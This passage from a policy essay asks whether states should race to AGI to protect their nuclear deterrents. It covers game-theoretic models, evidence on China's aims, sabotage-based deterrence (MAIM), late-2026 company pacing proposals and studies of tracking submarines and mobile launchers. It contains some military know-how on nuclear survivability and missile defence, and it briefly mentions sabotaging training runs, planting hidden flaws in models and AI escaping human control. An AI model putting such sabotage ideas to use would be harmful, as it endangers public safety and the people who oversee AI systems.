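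Katzke and Futerman also describe the race as a trust dilemma, with more extreme scores: 10 each if neither state races, 1 each if both do, and if only one does, 2 for that state and 0 for the other. Both sets of scores imply how much a state must trust its rival before it should hold back. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final scores:

- Holding back is worth 5*p* on average.
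- Racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*.

Holding back is better if *p* is more than one third. The same calculation with Katzke and Futerman's scores gives one ninth. These thresholds depend on exact numbers chosen only as illustrations, but whatever the numbers, the worse a race is compared with mutual restraint, the less trust a state needs to hold back.

The case against the insurance argument depends mostly on the increase from 3 to 5, which is open to challenge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the increase by the benefits of cooperation, such as shared safety research and agreed rules. But two states that distrust each other might both refrain from racing without cooperating in these ways. Their situation would be closer to the earlier version, in which a nervous government still races.

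The insurance argument could also fail even if the rival does race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a race between two states is dangerous enough to score −1 instead of 1, a state would do better to hold back and accept the 0. Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a warning, expresses the opposite preference.

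But holding back would not remove the risk of extinction, because the rival could lose control of its own AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge. If the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger may exist already, and the case against racing depends on how much a second racer adds.

### How one state's choice affects the other's

Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state that cares only about its survival would race. In their example, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it chooses to build.

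The example treats China's 20 per cent as fixed. If American restraint, perhaps backed by an agreement, brought that figure below 10 per cent, the United States would be safer holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly give this answer to people who would race in case a rival does. Racing may convince the rival that it must race too, or that mutual restraint is impossible when it is not, while a state that holds back can still try to stop its rival with threats or agreements. They take no position on how to treat a rival certain to race regardless, because they don't think any real state is like that.

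A rough calculation shows how much the rival's response to the United States could matter. Among their revised scores that count the dangers and reduce the prize, the set most favourable to insurance gives the United States 3 if the rival holds back, whatever the United States does. If the rival races, the United States gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. If the rival is equally likely to race or hold back regardless of what the United States does, racing is worth 2 on average and holding back 1.5. But if the rival has an 80 per cent chance of holding back when the United States does, and only a 20 per cent chance when the United States races, racing is worth 1.4 and holding back 2.4.

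These probabilities are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect a reaction but don't measure it. But an advocate of insurance who ignores the reaction is assuming that it is zero. That is the least plausible figure, because it requires China to be indifferent to an American project that might leave China unable to defend itself.

### Is China racing?

American restraint will change little if China is already racing as fast as it can, but if it isn't, American racing could prompt it to start.

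*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) argues in detail that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. In 2020, Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. Four months later, the government's "AI+" plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also believes that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, and that AGI is a goal of China's national government as well as of companies such as DeepSeek.

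This evidence shows ambition more clearly than racing. Johnson describes advanced research and the spread of AI through the economy as equal pillars of Chinese policy. Much of the AI+ plan concerns using AI in science, industry and public administration, and a state can want all of this without sacrificing caution to be first.

Some of the evidence also depends on translation. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. In March 2026, China's new five-year plan encouraged developers to explore paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion, notes that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. One participant cites an argument that "general-purpose" is the better translation, which would weaken Johnson's reading of earlier plans. It would not change the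 evidence from the Beijing institute, whose stated aim is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.

Other analysts think the Chinese government has different priorities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers compete mainly to make AI cheaper to run, get people to adopt it, and build it into cars, phones and robots. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba are exceptions who talk about AGI much as Americans do. Kyle Chan drew a similar contrast in testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials preoccupied with state control and widespread domestic use. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an escalating race between the US and China powerful but misleading.

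Some critics suspect the motives of people who tell that story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story's stronger forms circulate almost exclusively in the West, and that many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. On this account, the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. The suspicion is reasonable, but the story could still be true even if its promoters profit from it.

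The two governments' decisions about chips may be better evidence of whether they are racing to AGI than anything written on the subject. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity, because American export controls and a shortage of money prevent its companies from matching American computing power. But access to more chips might not be enough to make China race. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have bought as many as it could. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington isn't committed to racing, since it would hardly have allowed the sales if it were.

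The most recent signs of whether China is racing are mixed. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of AI improving itself "very plain". But that same month, November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatens human survival. Days later, after meeting Xi, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Openness is another sign, because a racing state would want to keep its best models to itself. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers felt no official pressure to stop releasing theirs, although Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

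On balance, the Chinese government seems to want general AI without making it a priority to be first, while some Chinese companies are much keener. This evidence is nearly all public, so it can't rule out a secret programme, but a programme large enough to win the race would be as hard for China to hide as for the United States.

### When both states buy insurance

A strategist in Beijing can make the same insurance argument, and has more to worry about than an American one. China has far fewer warheads and less computing power than the United States, and American officials talk openly about winning the AI race.

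If China then begins to race, American analysts will take this as proof that the United States was right to insure. Chinese analysts will draw the same conclusion about their own country from the American response. This can happen even if neither government wants to dominate the other. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma. One state's effort to feel safer makes another feel less safe, and the second state's reaction leaves both worse off. In the trust dilemma, two states that would each prefer to score 5 can end up with 1 because neither trusts the other enough.

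Racing protects a state only to the extent that it makes that state less likely to fall dangerously far behind. Insuring one house against fire doesn't make the house next door more likely to burn, but a state that races makes its rival more likely to fall behind. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, their relative positions stay the same and neither gains any protection. Both will also have given up time they could have spent making AI safe.

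American advocates can reply that the United States has many more advanced chips, so China may not be able to speed up by the same amount. This may be true for some years. But if China cannot keep up, it might turn to theft, sabotage or attack. The further behind it falls, the less reason the United States also has to insure against Chinese AI.

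## The case for protecting nuclear forces and limiting AI instead

A government worried about its nuclear deterrent can strengthen it or try to slow down the AI that threatens it. People who favour this approach mostly accept that AGI might break deterrence, but they don't think building AGI first is a sensible response.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states adapt. If it does, a state can go through a period of vulnerability in which a rival might be able to disarm it. A racing state tries to make sure that its rival is the vulnerable one in any such period. It could instead try to prevent such a period by adapting faster or by slowing AI down on both sides.

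### What Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible, but they don't want governments to assume it won't. They worry most about a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within weeks or months. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that governments should take this seriously even if they think it improbable. She first suggests employing people who understand AI and can apply that knowledge to nuclear policy. AI researchers know what is coming but are not experts on deterrence, and nuclear specialists don't always follow the latest AI. For example, a naval planner who hasn't heard about a breakthrough in analysing sensor data can't prepare for it.

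Lalwani also listed some "no-regrets moves", which would be worth making whether or not takeoff is fast:

- Include AI experts alongside nuclear ones when making policy.
- Review nuclear systems rigorously for flaws that advanced AI could exploit, especially in cyberspace.
- Choose words carefully when talking about racing to AI or about AI as a wonder weapon, since such talk could worsen nuclear competition.
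- Keep channels open to rivals for use in a crisis, pursue arms control, and strengthen the political and legal restraints on using nuclear weapons.

The review of nuclear systems looks like the most urgent of these recommendations, because Winter-Levy considers hacking both the most plausible way for AI to threaten command networks and the hardest to assess. The advice about careful language is the hardest to combine with racing, because a president who tells voters that the winner of the AI race wins everything will struggle to persuade Beijing that American AI does not threaten Chinese submarines.

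These moves are cheap and provoke nobody, but they wouldn't protect a submarine that a rival could already locate. A state has to change its nuclear forces to protect the submarine.

### Making nuclear forces harder to destroy

A defender only has to keep an attacker from being sure it has found every weapon, and simple equipment can do this. A state with mobile launchers can hang netting over its roads so that satellite images don't show which stretch hides a launcher. It can also build decoys that look and move like launchers, which gives the attacker more vehicles to track and less confidence in each sighting.

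It can also make the trucks drive faster. In open country, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour for the half hour that a missile takes to arrive could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 2,800, because the area grows with the square of the speed, and the attacker must search or bombard more than twice as much ground. Real roads narrow the search, but a faster truck still gives the attacker more ground to cover.

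Submarines can use decoys too. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a navy could play recordings of a submarine through a powerful underwater loudspeaker, or jam an enemy's sensors. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home and guard those waters with their own sensor networks.

A state can protect its communications by isolating them from outside networks and keeping several independent systems that use different frequencies and software, so that a single flaw is unlikely to disable them all. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so using AI to locate them more precisely would not help an attacker much.

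If a rival builds a good missile shield, a state can add decoys to its missiles. Decoys often cost much less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The state can also build weapons that bypass the shield. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles to its target.

| Measure | Does it need advanced AI? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
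| Netting, decoys and faster launchers | No | More road accidents involving nuclear missiles |
| Isolated or quieter communications | No, though AI can help find flaws | Orders and corrections arrive late or not at all |
| Authority to launch at lower levels | No | A junior commander fires by mistake |
| More warheads and unusual delivery systems | Mostly not | Rivals respond with more weapons |
| Software defences for command networks | Increasingly | A defensive tool introduces new flaws |

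Delegating launch authority is the most worrying of these. Leaders want their nuclear forces always to fire when ordered and never to fire otherwise, but a change that helps with one often hurts the other. If a government fears that hackers could cut it off from its submarines, it can let the captains decide whether to launch. An attacker then gains less from silencing the leadership, but a captain whose radio fails might wrongly conclude that the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that the leadership had been destroyed. This protected the Soviet deterrent, but an error in the system could have triggered a launch by mistake.

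So, like racing, protecting nuclear forces has drawbacks, including an added chance of nuclear war. But governments can start with safer measures such as netting, bunkers and spare radio links, which don't help anyone attack Beijing or Moscow. Extra warheads make such an attack easier, and so do the anti-satellite weapons that a state might use in a crisis to stop an enemy's satellites from finding its launchers.

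An advocate of racing can reply that a rival with far better AI would outbuild every countermeasure. Its factories could turn out sensors faster than the defender could hang netting, and its AI could learn to recognise each new decoy within days. This is a serious objection, and whether countermeasures would keep pace is partly a technical question. But factories are visible, and as Winter-Levy pointed out, a state that fills the ocean with sensors or builds a massive missile shield makes physical changes that others can see, which gives them time to respond. The objection is more convincing for software, because a rival might suddenly get much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and other states would not necessarily know.

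### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Protecting nuclear weapons does nothing to stop the AI race itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can stop each other from winning it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. A state that builds superintelligence endangers all the others, whether it keeps control of the system or loses it.
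2. AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A rival could secretly corrupt a training run, or physically attack a data centre.
3. Any state that makes a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage it.
4. Knowing this, no state makes the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the data centres.

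MAIM is attractive to a state worried about its deterrent because the state only has to be able to sabotage someone else's superintelligence, which is much cheaper than building its own. Russia, which can't compete in AI, may have more reason than China to rely on threats of sabotage.

Critics doubt that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. Oscar Delaney of IAPS gives the most useful account of the debate, using the case of an American lead that China wants to stop. Delaney breaks the theory into claims about three decisions and estimates how likely each is to hold:

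- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent.

The first claim could be wrong because China doesn't foresee the danger. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. The claim could also be wrong because China trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it.

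The second claim has attracted more criticism. Unlike a nuclear explosion, AI progress is gradual, so China would have no obvious moment to act. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time. China might also fear American retaliation, or expect to copy or steal American advances before the gap became dangerous. Delaney replies that vague red lines can still deter. Nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that its jets would never be shot down. China could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States where the limits were before anyone fired a missile.

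Rather than surrender, the United States might move its AI underground or spread training across many sites. That would be slow and expensive, and China could meanwhile claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models, which would make the Pentagon hesitate to rely on them for anything important.

These percentages are one analyst's guesses, but they are useful for comparing policies. A one-in-four chance of a delay is weak protection for a state that has no other. But a government that finds MAIM too unreliable to depend on could still find it a good reason not to race. The first two claims together give a 42 per cent chance that China would see a lone American superintelligence as a mortal threat and seriously damage the project. The chance that China does this and the United States refuses to back down is 17 per cent.

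MAIM is also hard to combine with other safety measures. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the strictest security for data centres, because rivals need to be able to see and sabotage what is inside. But weak security also makes it easier for a rival to steal a finished model.

Limiting AI works better alongside secure nuclear forces. If Beijing is confident in its submarines and launchers, it has less to fear from American AI and less reason to sabotage it. Washington therefore benefits from China's confidence in its own deterrent, though American planners may find this hard to accept. Secure nuclear forces would not, however, reduce the fear that an American AI might escape human control.

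### The pacing proposals of late 2026

An agreement to limit AI could serve the same purpose as threats of sabotage with much less danger. Until recently, most proposals for such limits came from outside the leading AI companies. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two of those companies published their own.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators with much the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most relevant to nuclear deterrence, because a fast takeoff would most likely come from AI systems that design their successors. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable.

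Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this itself, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

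These measures might not buy much time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
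| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

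OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, where the loss *L* is the average of −ln *p* over a passage and *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluator METR who isn't sure this is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently.

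Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would also be easy to game and would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. The objection matters even more for nuclear deterrence, because a system trained to pick out submarines from sonar recordings could be extremely dangerous without being unusually good at predicting text.

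Neither company designed its proposal to protect nuclear forces. Slower AI development would still give navies and missile forces more time to adapt, provided both sides slowed down. If only American companies slow down, the United States loses part of its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than that lead, but only slightly if the lead is 6 months. This supports the view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which Amodei shares, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chips.

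Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. If he is right, the limits have to include China as well as the United States. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, and welcomed a White House move to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

### Limits that rivals can check

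Arms control has worked best when each side could count the other's weapons. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Chips are probably the closest equivalent to missiles in AI. Large training runs need huge numbers of them, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chip sales, keeping inventories, and changing the chips' built-in software so that they report their location. The main purpose is to keep chips away from terrorists, but two governments could use the same records to check on each other.

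Counting chips would not show what they were being used for, or whether someone had found a way to train the same model with a tenth as many. An inspector with an employee's access could find out more. But an inspector who understood a rival's AI well enough to judge it would also know enough to copy it, a risk the US and Chinese governments would both immediately recognize.

Hidden cheating is a bigger problem with AI than it was with missiles. A few secret warheads change little when each side has hundreds, but a secret AI project could matter a great deal if takeoff is fast. Each government will be tempted to cheat first if it can't be sure that the other is complying. Secure nuclear forces reduce that temptation by limiting what a cheat could do with its hidden AI, so inspections can be less perfect.

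Advocates of racing also object that the leader has little reason to sign an agreement limiting AI, because it would give up what it expects to win and the states behind it have nothing to offer in return. OpenAI says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

The objection has some force against a leader that wants to dominate, but much less against one that only wants insurance. If the United States is so far ahead that it sees no point in a limit, it has little need to insure against Chinese AI. If its lead is small, it might lose, so it should want a limit while it still has something to bargain with. A limit also protects the leader from sabotage and from a rival's careless attempt to catch up. The difficult case is a China that has pulled ahead and sees no need to negotiate. That possibility is a reason for Washington to seek an agreement early, and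 perhaps also to avoid falling far behind.

### Racing only if warning signs appear

A government could also prepare to race without racing. Japan has the plutonium and the engineers to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly, but has never built any. In the same way, a state could acquire chips, power stations and skilled researchers, keep its models secure, and still limit how quickly it lets AI improve AI. It would speed up only if it saw signs of danger, such as a rival automating its AI research, building sensor networks across the oceans, or refusing to discuss limits.

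The closest published plan comes from Lifland, who wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing, while the US government tried to slow China down. Lifland's trigger is a failed negotiation rather than a threat to submarines, but a plan could use both.

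In insurance terms, the state pays a small premium now for the right to buy full cover later. Waiting is safe only if the state has enough time between the first reliable warning and the moment when the deterrent would fail to catch up in AI or repair its forces. A new class of submarines takes well over a decade to design and build, so any warning would probably come too late to start one. A state that has already stockpiled decoys and trained crews to use them might respond within days.

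However, preparation can look like racing from outside. A Chinese satellite can photograph a new American data centre but can't show whether its owners mean to hold back. A state that wants to wait therefore has to let rivals inspect some of what it builds, or they will mistake its preparations for racing.

Advocates of racing object that the warning may come too late or not at all. A leap in a rival's ability to analyse intelligence could leave no trace until the rival used it. In a takeoff lasting weeks, a government might spend all of *W* arguing about whether the evidence was real. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union was slow to respond when the US Navy became good at tracking its submarines, and that the American advantage may have lasted for much of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s.

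The risk of a breakthrough that comes without warning is the best argument against waiting, but it mostly supports starting early on protections that take a long time. States can add decoys and spare communications and review old software before any warning, and these measures help against breakthroughs that nobody has noticed. Waiting would fail against a leap so sudden that it defeated all of these measures at once, but racing would succeed only if the racing state happened to make the leap itself.

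## How likely AI is to break a nuclear deterrent, and whether being first would help

Racing to AGI protects a nuclear state only if AI could otherwise disarm it and reaching AGI first would prevent that. Most of the evidence on whether AI could disarm a state comes from studies of sensors, missiles and Cold War intelligence, which mostly leave out AGI. There is less evidence on whether being first would help.

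### Finding submarines

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable retaliatory forces for the next 20 years and beyond. Part of his argument is statistical. A navy searching a large area of ocean has to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a submarine or just noise. If its software is too sensitive, false alarms swamp the crew, and if it isn't sensitive enough, it misses real boats. Better software improves this trade-off but can't remove it. If a system made a million decisions an hour and mistook noise for a submarine only once in 100,000 times, it would still report ten imaginary submarines every hour. The United States normally has only eight or nine missile submarines at sea, according to Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

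Submarines also move into water that the searcher has already covered. In the standard model of random search, the chance of finding a boat within time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. That chance is 63 per cent after one sweep and 95 per cent after three. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of finding each of eight boats would have only a 66 per cent chance of finding them all, and would then have to track them all until the attack.

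Other sensors might avoid some of these problems. Pimpale suggests radar satellites that spot submarines' wakes, laser satellites that can see down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones that follow a submarine once a satellite has found it. Stefanick agrees that radar can sometimes detect a wake, but knows of no evidence that it can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines, which travel slowly at great depth. The drones would have to do most of the finding and following, and today's drones can't operate on their own for long enough.

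Stefanick also argues that new sensors help the hiding side more than the searching side, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near home. But he expects the two sides' technology to improve in parallel, and a large AI lead would prevent that. So his study is good evidence about ordinary competition but much weaker evidence about a fast takeoff in one country.

The danger also differs between countries. The United States, where people most often argue for racing, has the submarines that are hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. China's are noisier and stay in a few seas near home, though a retired US Navy intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be certain of finding even these in a crisis.

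### Finding mobile launchers

In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated how well groups of radar satellites could track missile trucks, then modelled nuclear attacks based on the resulting data. Tracking the trucks took at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total, and cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald adds that other scholars underestimate how well the trucks can survive because they assume crews will operate them badly.

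Li, in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, also expects simple countermeasures to defeat persistent radar tracking, but he doesn't think China's DF-31 missiles are guaranteed to survive, because the American arsenal is so large. An attacker with enough warheads can bombard the whole area where a missile truck might be.

AI could make the satellites much cheaper, but MacDonald's conclusion depends more on the countermeasures than on the price. A better objection is that an enemy can find a truck without satellites. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, point out that a Soviet mobile missile travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a field kitchen, which all had to communicate. By listening for years, an enemy could learn where the convoys went and what their coded place names meant. In 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme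 to target these missiles. According to a declassified history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them, but the programme's results are still secret.

Long and Green think the Gulf War of 1991, which sceptics often cite, is a poor guide to nuclear war. American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. But the Iraqis used landlines and couriers instead of radio, the Americans had not studied their hiding places beforehand, and an attacker with nuclear weapons doesn't need to know exactly where a launcher is. AI should also be very good at sorting through years of intercepted messages. Nets over roads would not protect a launcher whose crew gave away its position by radio.

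### Disabling command networks

Outsiders struggle to assess nuclear command networks because almost everything about them is secret. Long and Green cite an account in which American eavesdroppers found a flaw that would have let the United States stop Moscow's orders from reaching its missile forces, submarines and aircraft. The Soviets apparently fixed it later. If the account is true, humans found a potentially disastrous weakness in a superpower's command network without AGI.

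Exploiting such a flaw is harder than finding it. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the attacker would probably need lasting access to the network, which the other side might notice. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war, so it would have to practise on a model of the network that might be wrong.

Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons themselves are not networked and can work with very old technology. The first atomic bombs contained no computers. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests protecting radio orders with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He also observes that jamming or hacking a network would disable it only temporarily. An AI-assisted cyberattack therefore seems much more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it.

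### Whether an attacker could be sure of success

Fearon argues that even an attacker with AGI could neither test a disarming strike nor reliably estimate its chance of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right the first time. If a strike depended on 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.99 per cent of the time, the strike would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. If each step worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker would struggle to know which of these two levels of reliability its own forces had.

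This calculation makes a strike look somewhat harder than it is, since an attacker can use backups, such as two warheads for each silo. But backups don't help if they all fail for the same reason. A new kind of decoy that fooled one sensor would probably fool all the others of the same type.

An attacker could test some parts of the plan, such as its tracking of submarines. During the Cold War, the US Navy produced daily reports on the positions of Soviet submarines, and a navy can check such reports against the boats that return to port. So a government could be confident that it can track submarines without being confident that the strike would work.

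Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further. According to Fearon, Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* argues that combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture of an enemy's forces may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could finish it. For example, if 20 similar trucks disappear under cloud and 20 reappear, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match them. A computer can find the best match between two such snapshots without checking every possibility, but matching trucks across many snapshots is much harder when some are decoys and others are missing.

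Results of this kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and good approximations are often possible. A disarming strike needs a nearly perfect answer, so Geist's argument is more relevant to it than to most uses of AI. But an attacker could make the problem easier by watching the trucks continuously. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure he would go as far as Geist. The safer claim is that no computer can recover information its sensors never collected.

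Doubt about success should deter most leaders, but not necessarily a reckless one. Pimpale also suggests that a state might display its new weapons and demand surrender without firing them. The weaker state could refuse, but it would risk losing its cities if the stronger state did not share its doubts about whether the weapons would work.

### Making a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, makes the most detailed case that AI could break deterrence. His argument runs as follows:

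1. Disarming a major nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible.
2. What matters is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, missile defence is a losing game.
3. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, engineering and administrative work behind military hardware, and cut its cost by a factor of ten.
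4. If interceptors then cost 100,000 dollars, while a rival without good AI still paid 1 million for each missile, the ratio would favour defence by ten to one.
5. The leading state could build satellites, interceptors and underwater drones faster than its rival could respond.

The example relies on a much larger cost reduction than the one forecast. It has the cost of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000, a hundredfold drop. A tenfold drop would make it cost $1 million, the same as the missile.

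Pimpale's cost evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research, development and administration make up about half of one company's spending and 70 per cent of the other's. If AI did all this work for free, their rockets would still cost between a third and a half as much as today. A tenfold saving would also require AI to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of production costs, and a hundredfold saving about 97 per cent. Some production costs could fall a lot. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over 100,000 dollars although its parts may cost a few thousand. But AI would not make metal, fuel and test ranges nearly free.

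The mid-2030s date assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, which may be too slow for software. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day programming tasks in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hardware is different because engineers have to build and test things, as Pimpale acknowledges. If physical tests take a fifth of a project's time and can't be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster.

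Building all this equipment would also probably make a surprise attack harder. Pimpale thinks an attack in peacetime would be easiest, because Russian and Chinese launchers would be in their garrisons and only a few submarines would be at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply. But he estimates that preparations would take two to five years, and a rival that saw tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit would probably not leave its launchers in their garrisons.

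### The price of a missile shield in space

Pimpale's plan depends heavily on missile defence, since even a good first strike would probably miss some weapons. The United States has only 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success. He proposes adding about 100,000 in orbit.

The best time to hit a missile is while its engines are burning, before it releases its warheads and decoys. An interceptor in low orbit is usually over the wrong part of the world, so a shield needs many in orbit for every one within reach of the missile, as Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) show in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*.

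The table below applies a simplified version of their method. It assumes that interceptors travel at 4 kilometres a second, are spread evenly around the globe, and get one shot at each missile. The delay is the time between the missile's launch and the interceptor's.

| Missile | Engine burn time | Interceptors needed per missile, 45-second delay | Interceptors needed per missile, 15-second delay |
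|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18, an older Russian missile | About 250 seconds | 240 | 180 |
| Topol, a Russian mobile missile | 186 seconds | 510 | 350 |
| Possible fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 3,400 | 1,400 |

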